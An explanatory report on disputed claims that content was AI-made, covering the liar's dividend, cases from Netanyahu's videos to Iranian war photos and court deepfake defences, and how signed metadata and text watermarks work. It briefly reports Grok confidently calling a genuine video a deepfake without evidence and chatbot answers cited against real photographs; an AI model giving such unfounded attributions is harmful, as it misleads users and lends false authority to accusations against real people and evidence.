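# Disputed claims that content was made by AI, and how AI labs and evaluators should handle them

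## Who disputes the origin of content, and what evidence can settle it

People often cannot tell AI-generated video, speech, pictures and prose from real recordings or human work. When they disagree about whether AI made something, an editor, a judge or an online crowd has to decide. In March 2026, amid rumours that the Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu had died in the war with Iran, social media users dismissed a genuine video of his press briefing as AI-made because one hand seemed to have six fingers. Netanyahu replied with another genuine video, filmed in a café, in which he held up both hands to show five fingers on each, but some viewers called that AI-made too.

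Just one day after the briefing, Tuquero (2026), in *No, Netanyahu didn't have six fingers during his press conference*, had checked the footage for the fact-checking site PolitiFact and found five fingers on each hand. The café clip still backfired, according to the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, because rumour and a wrong answer from Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, had already primed viewers to doubt it.

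### Two opposite errors

The Netanyahu case is an example of a false AI claim, in which someone says AI made or altered genuine content. The opposite error is disowned output, in which AI made the content but its user or publisher denies or hides that. For instance, a clip that circulated on X in October 2026 showed an officer freeing a bear cub from a concrete highway barrier while its mother looked on. Lead Stories reported in *FAKE Video Shows Officer Helping Mother Bear Free Her Stuck Cub* (2026) that OpenAI's Verify tool found a hidden mark that pointed to OpenAI's own generator.

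The wording of a claim does not show which kind of error is involved. "AI made this" was true of the bear but false of the prime minister. "I made this myself" may be an honest defence from a wrongly accused student or photographer, or a lie from someone whose essay a chatbot wrote. Always believing either statement will give the right answer in some disputes and the wrong one in others, as will any general rule about labels or proof.

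Requiring an AI label on every item an AI tool has touched makes it harder to pass off AI output that someone denies is AI-made, but it also makes it easier to discredit a real photograph. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), describes how. The attacker loads an authentic picture into an AI editor and makes a trivial change with a "fill" or "erase" function. The editor then attaches an accurate record that AI modified part of the image. A crude checking tool uses that record to label the whole picture as AI-generated or modified, which gives the attacker official-looking support for a false claim. Young and colleagues call this a reversal attack, and they recommend showing viewers the original image and the region that changed so that they can judge whether the edit mattered.

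Doubting any content that arrives without proof of origin has a similar drawback. It would catch many fakes, but it would also count against a bystander who films police violence on an ordinary phone. Young and colleagues expect this scepticism to grow as signed files become common. Presuming content genuine until someone shows otherwise protects the bystander but lets through fakes whose makers stripped the marks or used a model that never added any. The best rule therefore depends on which error does more harm in a given setting, and a newsroom on election night may weigh that differently from a university.

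### The liar's dividend

In February 2018 the American law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron wrote in *Deepfakes*, an essay for the site Lawfare, that awareness of deepfakes (realistic digital impersonations of real people) might give the public "a ready excuse to disregard unwelcome evidence". That July, in a draft of their law article *Deep Fakes*, they gave the name "liar's dividend" to the benefit a person gains by calling true, damaging evidence fake because convincing fakes exist. The *California Law Review* published the article in 2019.

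Chesney and Citron set this harm apart from the others in their survey, most of which come from fakes that persuade people of something that never happened. In this case, the liar denies a true accusation. They described two ways to do this. The liar can produce a doctored recording that contradicts the accusation, which they thought risky because someone may expose the forgery. Or the liar can call the authentic recording a deepfake, which takes no technical skill.

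Their central prediction was that the dividend flows "perversely, in proportion to success in educating the public" about deepfakes, so media literacy campaigns could make false denials more believable. They expected the slogan "fake news" to make denials more persuasive, and they expected people to accept a denial most readily when the recording showed something they did not want to believe. They argued that when facts become a matter of opinion, power passes to those whose opinions are most prominent, and authoritarian leaders gain. They also foresaw news organisations holding back real footage for fear of a hoax, and public figures giving up much of their privacy by paying for services that log their every movement as a standing alibi. They based these predictions on research into how people treat facts they dislike, and did not measure how often such denials succeed.

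Goldstein and Lohn (2024), in *Deepfakes, Elections, and Shrinking the Liar's Dividend*, an essay for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, refined the point about education. People who hear that online content is often false may get better at rejecting fakes but worse at accepting what is real. Education needs to improve discernment, the ability to tell the two apart, and a warning that only raises suspicion does not do this. Goldstein and Lohn suspected that much talk about deepfakes raises suspicion without improving discernment, though they noted that few studies had tested this directly. Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, a report for the news site Axios, found a similar concern among experts, who worried that AI campaign advertisements would lead American voters to doubt genuine material.

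The liar's dividend accounts for only some false claims that content was made by AI. Netanyahu wanted people to believe the café video, but strangers said it was fake. In September 2026 a community note on X, a correction that users write and rate, prompted a fact check of a clip in which the actor Mel Gibson criticises two California politicians. Lead Stories established in *Mel Gibson Video Criticizing Gavin Newsom And Karen Bass Is NOT Fake* (2026) that the clip was real. Some false AI claims are lies by people with something to hide, while others are honest mistakes or partisan wishful thinking. A penalty for lying might deter a politician, but it would do little about a viewer who miscounts the fingers in a real video and concludes that AI made it.

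### Four kinds of technical evidence

Signed metadata is a record attached to a file. The tool or camera that produced the file records how it did so and signs the record digitally. In C2PA, the main open standard, these records are called Content Credentials. Anyone with the file and a checking tool can learn which tool made or edited it and whether it has changed since signing. The record cannot show that the scene is true, and if it is lost, its absence doesn't settle where the file came from.

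A watermark is a hidden pattern in the pixels, sound or words, so it can remain after the metadata is lost. The provider (the company that offers the AI system) holds the key, and anyone with access to the matching detector can check whether that provider's system made the item. The absence of a mark proves little, since another company's system may have made the item, or somebody may have removed the mark.

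A classifier is software that guesses from style or artefacts whether content is AI-made. It doesn't need a mark in the content or any help from the provider, so a newsroom, university or private firm can run one. It estimates how closely an item resembles the AI content in its training data. That estimate cannot establish who made the item, and it becomes less reliable when new generators appear.

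In a record search, the provider checks a disputed item against its stored outputs, or against short codes (fingerprints) computed from them, to see whether its system produced the same item or something close. Only the provider can do this, and the search can't show whether another company's system made the item. A near match can also mislead, because someone may have fed a genuine photograph into the system to get a lookalike.

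Microsoft helped found the coalition behind C2PA, so Young and colleagues have a stake in signed metadata. But anyone can check their reason for ranking it highest, which is that the signature covers the exact file, so any later change breaks the match. Fingerprints tolerate small changes, so two different files can share one. Young and colleagues would reserve fingerprints for specialists who can examine each match by hand. The European Union ranks the methods similarly. In its June 2026 code of practice, it asks providers who sign to use both signed metadata and a watermark, while fingerprinting and logging are optional, according to IPTC (2026), the news industry's body for metadata standards.

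The origin of text is especially hard to establish. C2PA metadata can attach to a PDF or an office document, but it does not follow a paragraph that somebody pastes into an email. Paraphrasing weakens a text watermark, and short passages give a detector too little text to analyze. The EU code allows for this limit and, according to the law firm Freshfields, requires no watermark on text under 200 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. For a disputed paragraph, the only technical evidence is often a classifier's estimate or the provider's records.

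All four kinds of evidence are better at showing that AI took part than at showing that it did not. Goldstein and Lohn point out that an item no detector flags may still be a fake. The exception is metadata that a camera signs at the moment of capture, which can support a claim that a recording is genuine, but few cameras and phones add it yet. Without it, someone defending a real recording needs evidence from outside the file. Lead Stories ran the original Gibson clip through six tools, all of which rated it real, and pointed to press coverage of his remarks from the previous year. *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media* (Tuquero, 2026) reported that GetReal Security, a company that detects deepfakes, found no sign of AI in the café video, while two researchers at Northwestern University got mixed results. Better support came from the café's own pictures of the visit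 and from a September 2025 video of the same room, which showed the same beams and shelves that appeared behind Netanyahu.

### False positives and false negatives

A detector can make two kinds of mistake. In a false positive, it flags genuine content as AI-made, and in a false negative, it fails to flag AI-made content. Suppose an editor runs 20 AI-made clips and 80 genuine ones through a detector, which flags 18 of the AI-made clips and 4 of the genuine ones. That makes 2 false negatives and 4 false positives, so 4 of the 22 flagged clips are genuine.

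After two fakes slip through, the editor makes the classifier more sensitive. It now flags 19 of the 20 AI clips, one more than before, but it also flags 12 of the 80 genuine ones, eight more than before. A false positive can support a false claim that a genuine recording was made by AI, and a false negative can help someone deny that an AI clip was. Adjusting the sensitivity reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. Reducing both requires a better detector or another kind of evidence.

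### Who takes part in a dispute

The accused is the person whose content is in question, such as the student who handed in the essay, the photographer, or the politician in the recording. The accuser says that AI made the item. In the liar's dividend, one person is both, since the politician whom a recording incriminates also calls it fake. Goldstein and Lohn add that a staff member or an anonymous supporter can make the claim instead, so that the candidate loses less if it is disproved. The claim need not be specific either. A remark such as "we cannot know what to trust these days" casts doubt on a recording without asserting anything that an expert could disprove.

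The provider often holds the strongest evidence, because it controls the watermark key and whatever records it keeps. IPTC notes that outsiders still have to take a disputed image to each company's checking system in turn. A provider's chatbot can also add to the confusion. IBTimes UK's *'Proof-Of-Life' Or Deepfake?* reproduces Grok's reply labelling the café video a deepfake. The reply relied on the post's caption, which described the clip as the work of an unreleased AI, and on the assertion that no such event had taken place. It cited no watermark, metadata or stored output. Many users will not distinguish such an opinion from a technical check by the company that runs the chatbot.

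Evaluators, such as academic researchers, standards bodies and regulators, test detectors or models from outside the product teams and can report how often a given tool fails. The person who decides a dispute usually has no special access to the file's history. A court has to settle authentication, the legal question of whether an item is what the party offering it says it is. An editor faces much the same question with less time and no power to summon witnesses.

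There are four views on which of these parties should be responsible for establishing where content came from. One is that AI providers should mark everything their systems produce and check disputed files on request. Another is that cameras and publishers should attach proof of origin to genuine recordings, or "label what's real", as Adam Rose wrote in an essay for the journalism institute Poynter (2026). A third is that courts and editors should decide, weighing technical results alongside witnesses, sources and context. The most cautious view is that labs should attribute little content, because a wrong attribution can ruin an innocent person and the records that might prevent such a mistake are users' private conversations.

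## Genuine recordings called AI, and AI output passed off as human work

Each of the four views assumes that a particular party is well placed to settle a dispute, and that assumption can be checked against past disputes. Since 2022, these disputes have involved presidents, trial lawyers, war photographers and magazine editors. The dispute over Netanyahu's videos is among the best documented.

### Politics and war

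Rumours of Netanyahu's death were circulating before viewers counted his fingers in footage of his first press briefing of the war, on 12 March 2026. On 9 March, social media users shared videos of a burning house that they said belonged to his brother, but the news agency AFP found that the footage was unrelated to the family. Two days later, Netanyahu missed a military cabinet meeting, and someone posted an apparently AI-made clip of a man like him lying on rubble, in which two workers seem to merge and another vanishes. Many viewers of the briefing were therefore already looking for a sign that he wasn't really there. According to Tuquero, the phrase "Netanyahu is dead" appeared 218,580 times on six platforms between 9 and 17 March.

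People who called the video AI-generated pointed to an apparent sixth finger in a blurred freeze-frame. *Video Does NOT Show Netanyahu With Six Fingers On His Right Hand* (Thompson, 2026) compared that frame with the full recording from Israel's Government Press Office and explained the finger as a shadow on the side of the palm. Together with PolitiFact's check on 13 March, this comparison with the original footage answered the question within a day.

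Viewers raised new objections to the café clip of 15 March, saying that the coffee should have spilled, that a pocket seemed to warp and that a screen on the counter displayed the year 2024. The two Northwestern researchers, whose overall results were mixed, could read the date on the screen, which was in 2026. Chowdhury (2026), in *Is The Israeli PM Alive?*, describes a more thorough check. BOOM sent the clip to WITNESS, a human rights organisation that specialises in video evidence, and WITNESS passed it to three independent teams of experts. The teams used lip-sync, face-swap and motion detectors, among others, and none found significant evidence of AI manipulation. Some tools had flagged the pixels around the coffee cup, which the experts attributed to the sharp contrast between the cup and Netanyahu's jacket.

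BOOM published that result on 20 March, five days after the clip appeared. By then Netanyahu had posted another video, filmed outdoors, and X users had attached a community note calling it fake because a ring on his finger seemed to disappear. Compression or dropped frames almost certainly caused the effect. Tal Hagin, an analyst whom Chowdhury interviewed, said that when people learned that one piece of their evidence was wrong, they moved on to the next.

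An AI company could hardly have settled this dispute, since the absence of its own mark would not have ruled out another company's generator. The café's photographs, which it posted the same day as the clip, were stronger evidence because they came from a separate source.

Unlike Netanyahu's doubters, who had only stray pixels to go on, supporters of Iran's government could point to an actual fake. Iranian security forces killed thousands of protesters in January 2026, and a widely shared image of hundreds of bodies piled up in a Tehran morgue turned out to be AI-made. According to France 24's *How AI-generated images are being used to deny the massacre of protesters* (2026), government supporters then used that image to cast doubt on a genuine photograph from the same morgue, at Kahrizak.

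France 24's journalists answered them by verifying several videos that other people had filmed at Kahrizak, some in the courtyard where a woman stands in the disputed photograph. They also found pictures of the scene from other angles. Broadcasters had started checking this material within days of the killings. Eurovision News Spotlight's *Iran crackdown* (2026) covers three verified videos that the activist Vahid Online shared on 14 January, with captions dating them to 10 January. If the fake image carried a watermark, the company behind the generator could have confirmed that its system made it. But the videos would still have been needed to authenticate the genuine photograph.

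People who can vouch for such footage sometimes have good reason to keep quiet. On 29 December 2025, *Tehran's Tank Man* (Iran International) described a video of a lone protester who sat down in a Tehran street and refused to move as security forces approached on motorbikes. The man who shot it, Masud Piyahu, spoke publicly about it on 1 June 2026, the day before he was due to start a ten-year prison sentence. RFE/RL's *Iranian Man 'Going To Prison' For Filming Tehran's Tiananmen Moment* quotes him saying that he "never denied that I filmed that scene", though he had not meant the video to spread. His lawyers said he had posted it on a private account. A signed record from his phone would have supported the video from the first day without him having to speak, but it might also have helped the police find him. Rose warns in his Poynter essay that revealing a phone's serial number could endanger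 a whistleblower.

On 1 September 2025 a video spread online in which a small black bag and a long white object fly out of an upper window of the White House. The next day a White House official gave TIME magazine a statement implying that the video was real and showed a contractor at work. Hours later, when reporters asked President Trump about the video, he said it was "probably AI-generated" and gave as his reason that the building's armoured windows don't open (Bennett, 2025). His own press team had seemed to confirm the video earlier that day, as an Associated Press report in Newsday (2025) noted. Trump also told the reporters that if something really bad happened, he might just have to blame AI.

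Trump's staff had confirmed the video to TIME before he denied it was real, so nobody needed a forensic test or a call to an AI company. Trump may not have been lying, since he may not have known what his staff had said. His argument was about the windows, and he offered no evidence about the video file itself. If his staff had said nothing, reporters would have had to find the contractor or a second video to contradict him.

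People with no obvious stake in a recording also claim that it was made by AI. In January 2026, days after federal agents killed Alex Pretti in Minneapolis, a video surfaced of an earlier encounter between him and federal officers. Rose describes journalists dealing with many replies insisting that the video was AI-generated.

Emmanuel Macron's remarks of 21 October 2026 are harder to classify, because he was right that fakes were circulating but did not say which images he meant. Protests over the cost of living had turned into rioting and looting in Paris and other cities the weekend before, and Trump had blamed Muslim migrants without offering evidence. Speaking in Qatar, the French president complained of "AI-generated images depicting scenes that never actually happened in France" and said that some foreign leaders naively repeated such content. ABC News' *Macron blasts ‘stupid’ claims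 by Trump, others blaming Muslims migrants for riots* (2026), an Associated Press report, notes that he also did not explain how he knew the images were false.

Macron could have named several examples. Two days before he spoke, Loupia (2026), in *Pancartes truffées de fautes, Panthère rose, personnes âgées dénudées*, had reported that a girl holding a placard full of spelling mistakes had never marched, and that a picture of the Pink Panther in front of a riot police truck was made by AI. Elected politicians and a police union had shared such images without checking them. Other AI pictures supposedly showed an elderly couple who had been attacked. One post carrying them had passed three million views by 19 October, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Generated Images of Elderly Couple Spread During France Unrest* (2026), and on that day the Paris prosecutor's office told the broadcaster TF1 that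 it had no information to support the alleged assault. The day after Macron spoke, Turcev (2026), in *Cette image aérienne de Paris en feu a été créée par intelligence*, identified an aerial view of Paris in flames as AI-made. These fact-checks appeared between two and five days after the worst of the unrest on 17 October.

The unrest was also real, and genuine footage of it was spreading on the same platforms. *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026), a newsletter commentary, objects that an unspecific allegation can cast doubt on far more than the images the speaker meant. It says officials should name the clip, give a method of checking that others can repeat, and publish a correction if they were wrong. Macron could have met that standard with the press reports already available. AI companies could have made this easier. A watermark match on the pictures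 of the elderly couple would have been quicker to cite and harder to dispute than a prosecutor's lack of information, which bears on whether the assault happened, not on who made the pictures.

### Courts

Tesla's lawyers raised the possibility of deepfakes in a lawsuit over a 2018 crash that killed Walter Huang while his Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system was switched on. His family's lawyers wanted to question Elon Musk under oath about recorded statements, including a 2016 conference interview in which he said that two Tesla models could already drive themselves more safely than a person could. Tesla would not confirm that the recordings were genuine. Its lawyers said that Musk could not remember the details and that, like many public figures, he was the subject of many deepfakes. Goldstein and Lohn cite this as an example of the "deepfake defense".

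In a provisional ruling in April 2023, Judge Evette Pennypacker found the argument deeply troubling. She reasoned that accepting it would let any famous person say what they liked in public and later avoid responsibility by saying the recording might be fake. She ordered Musk to answer questions for up to three hours about whether he had made the statements.

Tesla never said a particular recording was fake. That would have been difficult, since Musk gave the interview on stage before an audience and the organisers posted the video online at the time. An AI company's records would have been irrelevant because the footage is from 2016, before the tools that could plausibly have faked it existed. The judge's remedy was to have Musk say under oath whether the words were his. The two sides settled in April 2024, just before the trial, so no jury weighed the recordings.

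Guy Reffitt was the first person to stand trial over the 6 January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. Goldstein and Lohn report that his lawyer claimed the prosecution's evidence was deepfaked. But the prosecutors had much more than one disputed clip. Reffitt had worn a camera on his helmet, and his son and a man who had travelled to Washington with him both testified against him. The jury convicted him on every count in March 2022. Another defendant, Joshua Doolin, also suggested that footage of him might be fake, and a court convicted him in 2023. In early 2021 no AI tool could have produced crowd scenes that matched across so many cameras, so the defence was weaker then than it would be now against a single clip without witnesses.

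In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a housing dispute in Alameda County, California, the judge concluded that the plaintiffs had submitted a deepfake as real testimony. The plaintiffs, who represented themselves, had filed a video that appeared to show a real witness. Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed that the woman's voice was disjointed and monotone, that her face was fuzzy and showed no emotion, and that she twitched and repeated an expression every few seconds. The same person appeared in another exhibit, which was authentic. Kolakowski dismissed the entire case on 9 September 2025. The plaintiffs asked her to reconsider, arguing that she had suspected the video was AI-made but had not proved it. She refused in November.

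The plaintiffs' objection failed because the video was so crude, but it would matter with a better fake, which might not have the twitching that Kolakowski noticed. An AI company could have done more here than in either of the other court disputes. If the tool that made the video had left a watermark, a positive result from the company's detector would have been direct evidence against the plaintiffs' objection. But the judge would have needed to know which company to ask, and the plaintiffs, who were best able to tell her, said that the video was real.

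### Journalism and publishing

In the spring and summer of 2025 several publications ran work by a freelance writer called Margaux Blanchard, who seems not to have existed. *Wired* published an article under that name about couples who marry inside video games, and Business Insider ran two personal essays. The scheme was exposed after Blanchard pitched a story to Jacob Furedi, the editor of a new magazine called *Dispatch*, about Gravemont, supposedly an old mining town in Colorado that had become a training ground for death investigators. Furedi could find no trace of the town, and Blanchard could not supply the public records behind the story when he asked for them. On 21 August 2025 the trade publication Press Gazette reported that at least six outlets had taken down articles under the Blanchard name. Some of the articles quoted people whom nobody could trace.

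*Wired* later published an account of its own mistake. Its editors became suspicious when Blanchard could not provide the details that the payment system required and asked for PayPal or a cheque. One editor ran the article through two AI detectors, and both rated it as probably human. Editors changed their minds only after looking more closely at the story's details and exchanging more messages with the writer.

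The invented town and interviewees show that the articles were fabricated, but not that AI wrote them, since human journalists have also made up sources. The conclusion that AI produced the text rests on the speed and range of the pitches, the false details, and editors' inability to confirm who the writer was, all taken together. That inference is reasonable, but an AI provider could in principle have supplied stronger evidence. If it kept its users' outputs, it might have found the article among them. *Wired*, however, had no way of knowing which provider to approach.

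Honest writers can also lose work because of detectors. Gizmodo reported in June 2024 on Kimberly Gasuras, a local journalist in Ohio who wrote blog posts for companies through a freelance platform, WritersAccess. The platform told her that a detector had flagged her work as AI. She replied that she had not used it, got no answer, and began running her drafts through other detectors before submitting them. Some months later the platform suspended her account for excessive AI use. She pointed to her 24 years as a news reporter, but the question was never settled, because the platform held no hearing at which she could have offered drafts or a document's editing history. An AI company could not have cleared her either, because the platform could have suspected another company's model.

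Photographers have better evidence to offer, though it may not help. On 1 March 2026 Erfan Kouchari photographed the aftermath of a strike on Niloofar Square in eastern Tehran for the Student News Network, which has ties to the Iranian state. Papers including *The Guardian* and *The Telegraph* published his pictures. An X user who claimed to be a visual effects artist then called them "very likely all AI-generated images", and posted coloured heatmaps of the photographs and answers from the chatbots Gemini and ChatGPT as evidence.

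anlen and Alimardani (2026), in *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War*, asked specialists to look at the heatmaps. Nikos Sarris, a researcher who works on image verification, said that detectors of AI images usually assess a picture as a whole, whereas maps that pick out small areas belong to older kinds of manipulation such as Photoshop edits. İlke Demir, who runs a company that works on the origins of content, thought that AI had made the heatmaps themselves, and noted that their legend read "Low / High / Map", which makes no sense.

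Kouchari answered on 2 March, the day after the strike, by posting his original files beside the edited versions. The people are in identical positions in both, but the published versions are much more heavily processed. He wrote that he did not expect even the raw photographs to persuade his accusers, and he later deleted the post, which had received 615 likes. His editing may explain part of the suspicion, because some photo filters use AI to enhance an image and can confuse automated checks. The strongest evidence came from Hamid Vakili, a colleague at the same agency, who had photographed the same scene seconds later from another position and had recorded other victims there. The two sets visibly matched, so no detector was needed. An AI company might have disowned the chatbot answers, but it could not have authenticated a photograph that had never passed through its systems.

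*The New York Times* had to defend a photograph in the same month. On 9 March it published a picture of crowds in Tehran after the announcement that Mojtaba Khamenei would be Iran's new supreme leader. The same day, an X account calling itself the Empirical Research and Forecasting Institute posted a thread that described the image as fabricated. The thread relied mainly on error level analysis, which recompresses a picture and highlights areas that lose more or less detail than the rest, a difference that can point to an edit. It drew more than 600,000 views.

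The journalist Craig Silverman found that the account had analysed a screenshot of an Instagram post, with the app's buttons and text still around the picture, rather than the photograph itself. Screenshots add compression, so the result was not evidence about the original. The account had also run the screenshot through a "normal map", a computer graphics tool for simulating how light falls on three-dimensional models, which turns any flat photograph into coloured patterns. Silverman calls this "forensic cosplay". The newspaper replied that the thread "misrepresents standard image compression behavior". These findings undermine the case against the photograph but don't prove that it is real. Readers still had to rely on the newspaper's account of its own picture, which many in the Iranian diaspora were not inclined to do.

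### How the truth came out

When people wrongly called a recording AI, the evidence that mattered nearly always came from outside the disputed copy: a longer version, another photographer, or someone who had been in the room. That evidence was often available within a day, and sometimes before the accusation. Corrections still did not easily reach the people who had seen the false claim, as the 615 likes on Kouchari's post suggest. Experiments have begun to test whether such accusations change minds.

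Detectors played a smaller part, and their record is mixed. The three teams that WITNESS recruited reached the right answer about the café clip, but they were experts who could explain why a tool had raised a false alarm. *Wired*'s editors trusted two tools without question and got the wrong answer. In January 2026, when Trump posted a genuine photograph of the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in handcuffs, *The New York Times* found detection tools of little help in deciding whether it was real. Tools did better that month with a picture the White House shared of a protester under arrest, which had been altered to add tears. Rose reports that several news outlets exposed the alteration, some with the help of detection tools.

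Forensic analysis matters more for audio of a private conversation, because there is no other recording and often no willing witness, so the audio may be the only evidence anyone can test. In 2023 an Indian politician insisted that embarrassing audio of him was AI-generated. Goldstein and Lohn report that research teams examined the clips and agreed that at least one was authentic.

This points to a bias in the record. Disputes get reported as settled when somebody finds an answer, which is easiest when the event was public and several cameras were filming. A recording that one person made of something everyone else present wants to deny is much less likely to get a fact-check with a clear verdict. Goldstein and Lohn expect politicians to be most tempted to lie about this kind of recording. So the success of second cameras and witnesses in the known cases is weak evidence of how often they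 will be available.

AI companies' evidence would have been most useful where the material really was AI-made, as with the Mendones video or the French riot pictures, and still carried a mark. OpenAI's tool identified the bear cub clip by such a mark. These marks don't help someone defending a genuine recording. Hagin asks for evidence in proportion to the claim. He argues that it takes little evidence to claim that a random TikTok video is AI-made, but a great deal to claim the same of a video on a government's official account.

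## View one: providers should mark their output and check files on request

OpenAI's tool could trace the bear cub clip because OpenAI had hidden a mark in its output before anybody disputed the clip. Supporters of the first view want every provider to do the same.

The best argument for this view is that a provider can control how often its text watermark detector wrongly flags a passage. The company can calculate how often a passage written without its secret key would match the watermark by chance, and can set the detector so that this happens once in a hundred passages, or once in a thousand. The rate is the same for a novelist as for someone writing in a second language, since neither knows the key. Outsiders can't offer this assurance because they don't have the key. A classifier may misjudge kinds of writing or photography that its training data left out, and nobody can say in advance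 how often.

Marking also takes little labour, because the provider's software marks every item when it is created. Journalists, by contrast, had to expose the fake pictures of the French riots one at a time.

### How a secret key marks text

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and a random number determines which one goes into the text. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) uses the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". The next word could well be "overcast" or "grey", and it rarely matters which.

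A watermark replaces that random number with one computed from the key and the few preceding tokens. The choice still looks random to a reader, who cannot predict the number without the key. But the company can recompute the number months later and check whether the text follows it.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the idea in 2022, and the simplest version goes by the name Gumbel-max. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal2*, a paper from Meta, give the formula. A function of the key, the preceding tokens and the candidate token produces a number R between 0 and 1 for each candidate. If p is the probability the model gave that candidate, the software writes whichever one has the largest value of

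R^(1/p)

The exponent handicaps unlikely words, so that over all possible keys each word comes up exactly as often as the model intended.

Suppose the model gives "grey" a probability of 0.6 and "overcast" 0.4, and the key produces 0.50 for "grey" and 0.90 for "overcast". Then "grey" gets 0.50^(1/0.6), or 0.31, and "overcast" gets 0.90^(1/0.4), or 0.77, so the sentence ends with "overcast". In another sentence, with different preceding words, the key might produce 0.70 for "grey" and 0.30 for "overcast". Then "grey" gets 0.55 and "overcast" gets 0.05, so the sentence ends with "grey".

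The detector needs the passage and the key, but not the model or the user's prompt. For each token in the passage it recomputes R and gives the token a score of

−ln(1 − R)

"Overcast" in the first sentence scores 2.30. If a person had written "grey" there, it would have scored 0.69. A single word is very little evidence, because plenty of people would also have written "overcast", so the detector adds up the scores for the whole passage. In text written without the key, the R values are random and the average score is 1 per token. Where the model used the key to choose between two equally likely words, it always took the one with the higher R, and the average rises to 1.5. Where only one word will do, there is no choice to make and the average stays at 1. Anthropic's example is the title of Newton's *Principia*, where only "Mathematica" can follow "Principia".

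A marked passage of 200 tokens, in which 120 were even choices between two words and 80 were forced, has an expected total of 120 × 1.5 + 80 × 1, or 260. An unmarked passage of the same length averages 200 and exceeds 234 only about once in a hundred times. A threshold of 234 will therefore usually catch the marked passage, with a false positive rate of about 1%. With only 50 tokens in the same proportions, the expected total is 65 and the threshold for a 1% rate is 68, so the detector fails to find the mark more than half the time.

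Editing has much the same effect as shortening. A word that a person swaps in scores 1 on average, and so do the few tokens after it, because the detector now computes their numbers from the changed preceding words. Repetition can instead push an unmarked passage past the threshold, because the score of a phrase that recurs ten times would count ten times. Sander and colleagues avoid this by scoring each combination of a token and its preceding words only once.

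### SynthID-Text and textGrain

A drawback of Gumbel-max is that a user who asks the same question twice gets the same answer, because the key and the preceding words determine every choice. The schemes that Anthropic and OpenAI have deployed both leave part of each choice to chance.

Anthropic marks Claude's text with a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024 and uses in its own Gemini models. The software draws a pool of candidate tokens at random from the model's probabilities, so a likely token may appear several times. It then runs a knockout tournament, and in each round it scores every candidate using the key and the preceding words, keeps the higher-scoring one in each pair, and breaks ties at random. The winner is added to the text. Because the pool differs each time, the answers vary. The detector recomputes the scores for the words in the finished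 text, and marked text contains more high scores than chance would produce.

OpenAI built its own scheme, textGrain. At each step the software makes several adjusted copies of the model's probabilities, each favouring different words according to the key. The copies average out to the original. The key selects one copy, and the model makes a fresh random choice from it. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, write that textGrain is set apart by an explicit budget for how much of the randomness at each step the key may remove. A budget of zero means no watermark, and raising it makes the mark easier to find but the answers less varied. On a help page about its provenance signals, OpenAI says it didn't adopt SynthID-Text because of this control, and that it can increase the strength in languages where the mark is harder to find.

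OpenAI reports that in its own tests textGrain caught at least as much marked text as SynthID-Text. Sander and colleagues, whose employer has a rival scheme, compared the two on Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model, with settings that made the answers equally varied. Each scheme caught 89% of 200-token answers at a false positive rate of one in a thousand. When the researchers turned on speculative decoding, a common way of speeding up a model, SynthID-Text caught 50% and textGrain 67%. In speculative decoding, a smaller model drafts several tokens ahead, and the main model keeps those it accepts and replaces the first one it rejects. The replacement tokens made up about a third of the text, and they are hard to mark with the same key. OpenAI's own procedure for speculative decoding raised textGrain's figure to 84%, but the main model accepted fewer drafts, which reduced the speedup.

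Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee proved that textGrain has a weakness in very long texts where people have rewritten most of the words and the model was nearly certain of the rest. Under some of these conditions, a good test can still find a Gumbel-max mark, but no test of textGrain's scores can do better than guessing. They attribute this to textGrain's small, fixed number of adjusted copies, since another scheme with just as much randomness does not have the problem. Because the result concerns heavily edited text, it has little bearing on an essay that a student pastes in unchanged.

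Both companies say that readers cannot tell watermarked text from unwatermarked text. According to Anthropic, Google DeepMind served watermarked answers to some Gemini users and found no significant change in their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI also saw no change in thumbs-down rates. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) reports that some commentators nevertheless called Claude's watermark an unacceptable adulteration of the text.

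That paper raises a harder problem for the argument that the watermark's error rate is known: nobody outside Anthropic can inspect the watermark as the company runs it. An independent audit would have to cover the strength settings, the point at which the software switches the mark off because the next word is too predictable, the handling of the keys, the detector's threshold, and performance in different languages and types of writing. The mathematics gives the false positive rate of an ideal scheme, but for now outsiders have to take the company's word on whether the working detector achieves it.

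Sander and colleagues offer a partial remedy. Their scheme, TextSeal2, merges two keys into one, and the provider can publish the first and keep the second private. Anyone can then run a weaker test with the public key, while the provider can run the full test and use the private key to expose attempts to tamper with the public signal. The provider would no longer be the only one able to check text, but the two tests will sometimes give different results.

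### Signed metadata and a watermark in the same file

Images can carry both kinds of mark. When a generator saves a picture with Content Credentials, it writes a record, called a manifest, of which tool made the picture, when, and by what action. It computes a code from the exact contents of the file, adds the code to the manifest, and signs the manifest with a private key tied to a certificate in the company's name. A checking tool recomputes the code, verifies the signature, and checks the certificate against a list of trusted issuers.

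But the manifest is easy to lose. A screenshot is a new file without one, and platforms often strip metadata from uploaded pictures. The image, audio and video versions of SynthID are harder to lose. Google trains the software that adds the pattern together with the software that finds it, so that the pattern survives ordinary handling such as cropping and compression. The pattern carries much less information than a manifest, often only that it is present, and heavy cropping or compression can still destroy it.

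OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) announced in May that the company was adding Google's watermark to images that already carried Content Credentials. If someone makes a picture of a burning street in ChatGPT and posts the original file, a checker can read the tool and often the time of creation from the Content Credentials. If someone else takes a screenshot of the picture in a messaging app, the credentials are lost, but the checker can still find the watermark and trace the picture to OpenAI. If a third person prints the screenshot, photographs the print and crops the photo to one corner, both signals may be gone.

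The manifest may instead outlast the watermark if someone compresses the pixels heavily but the editing software keeps and re-signs the record of where the picture began. Other types of content have less protection. OpenAI's audio has a watermark but no Content Credentials, while its PDFs have Content Credentials but no watermark. Claude's image files carry only Content Credentials, so a screenshot removes Anthropic's only mark.

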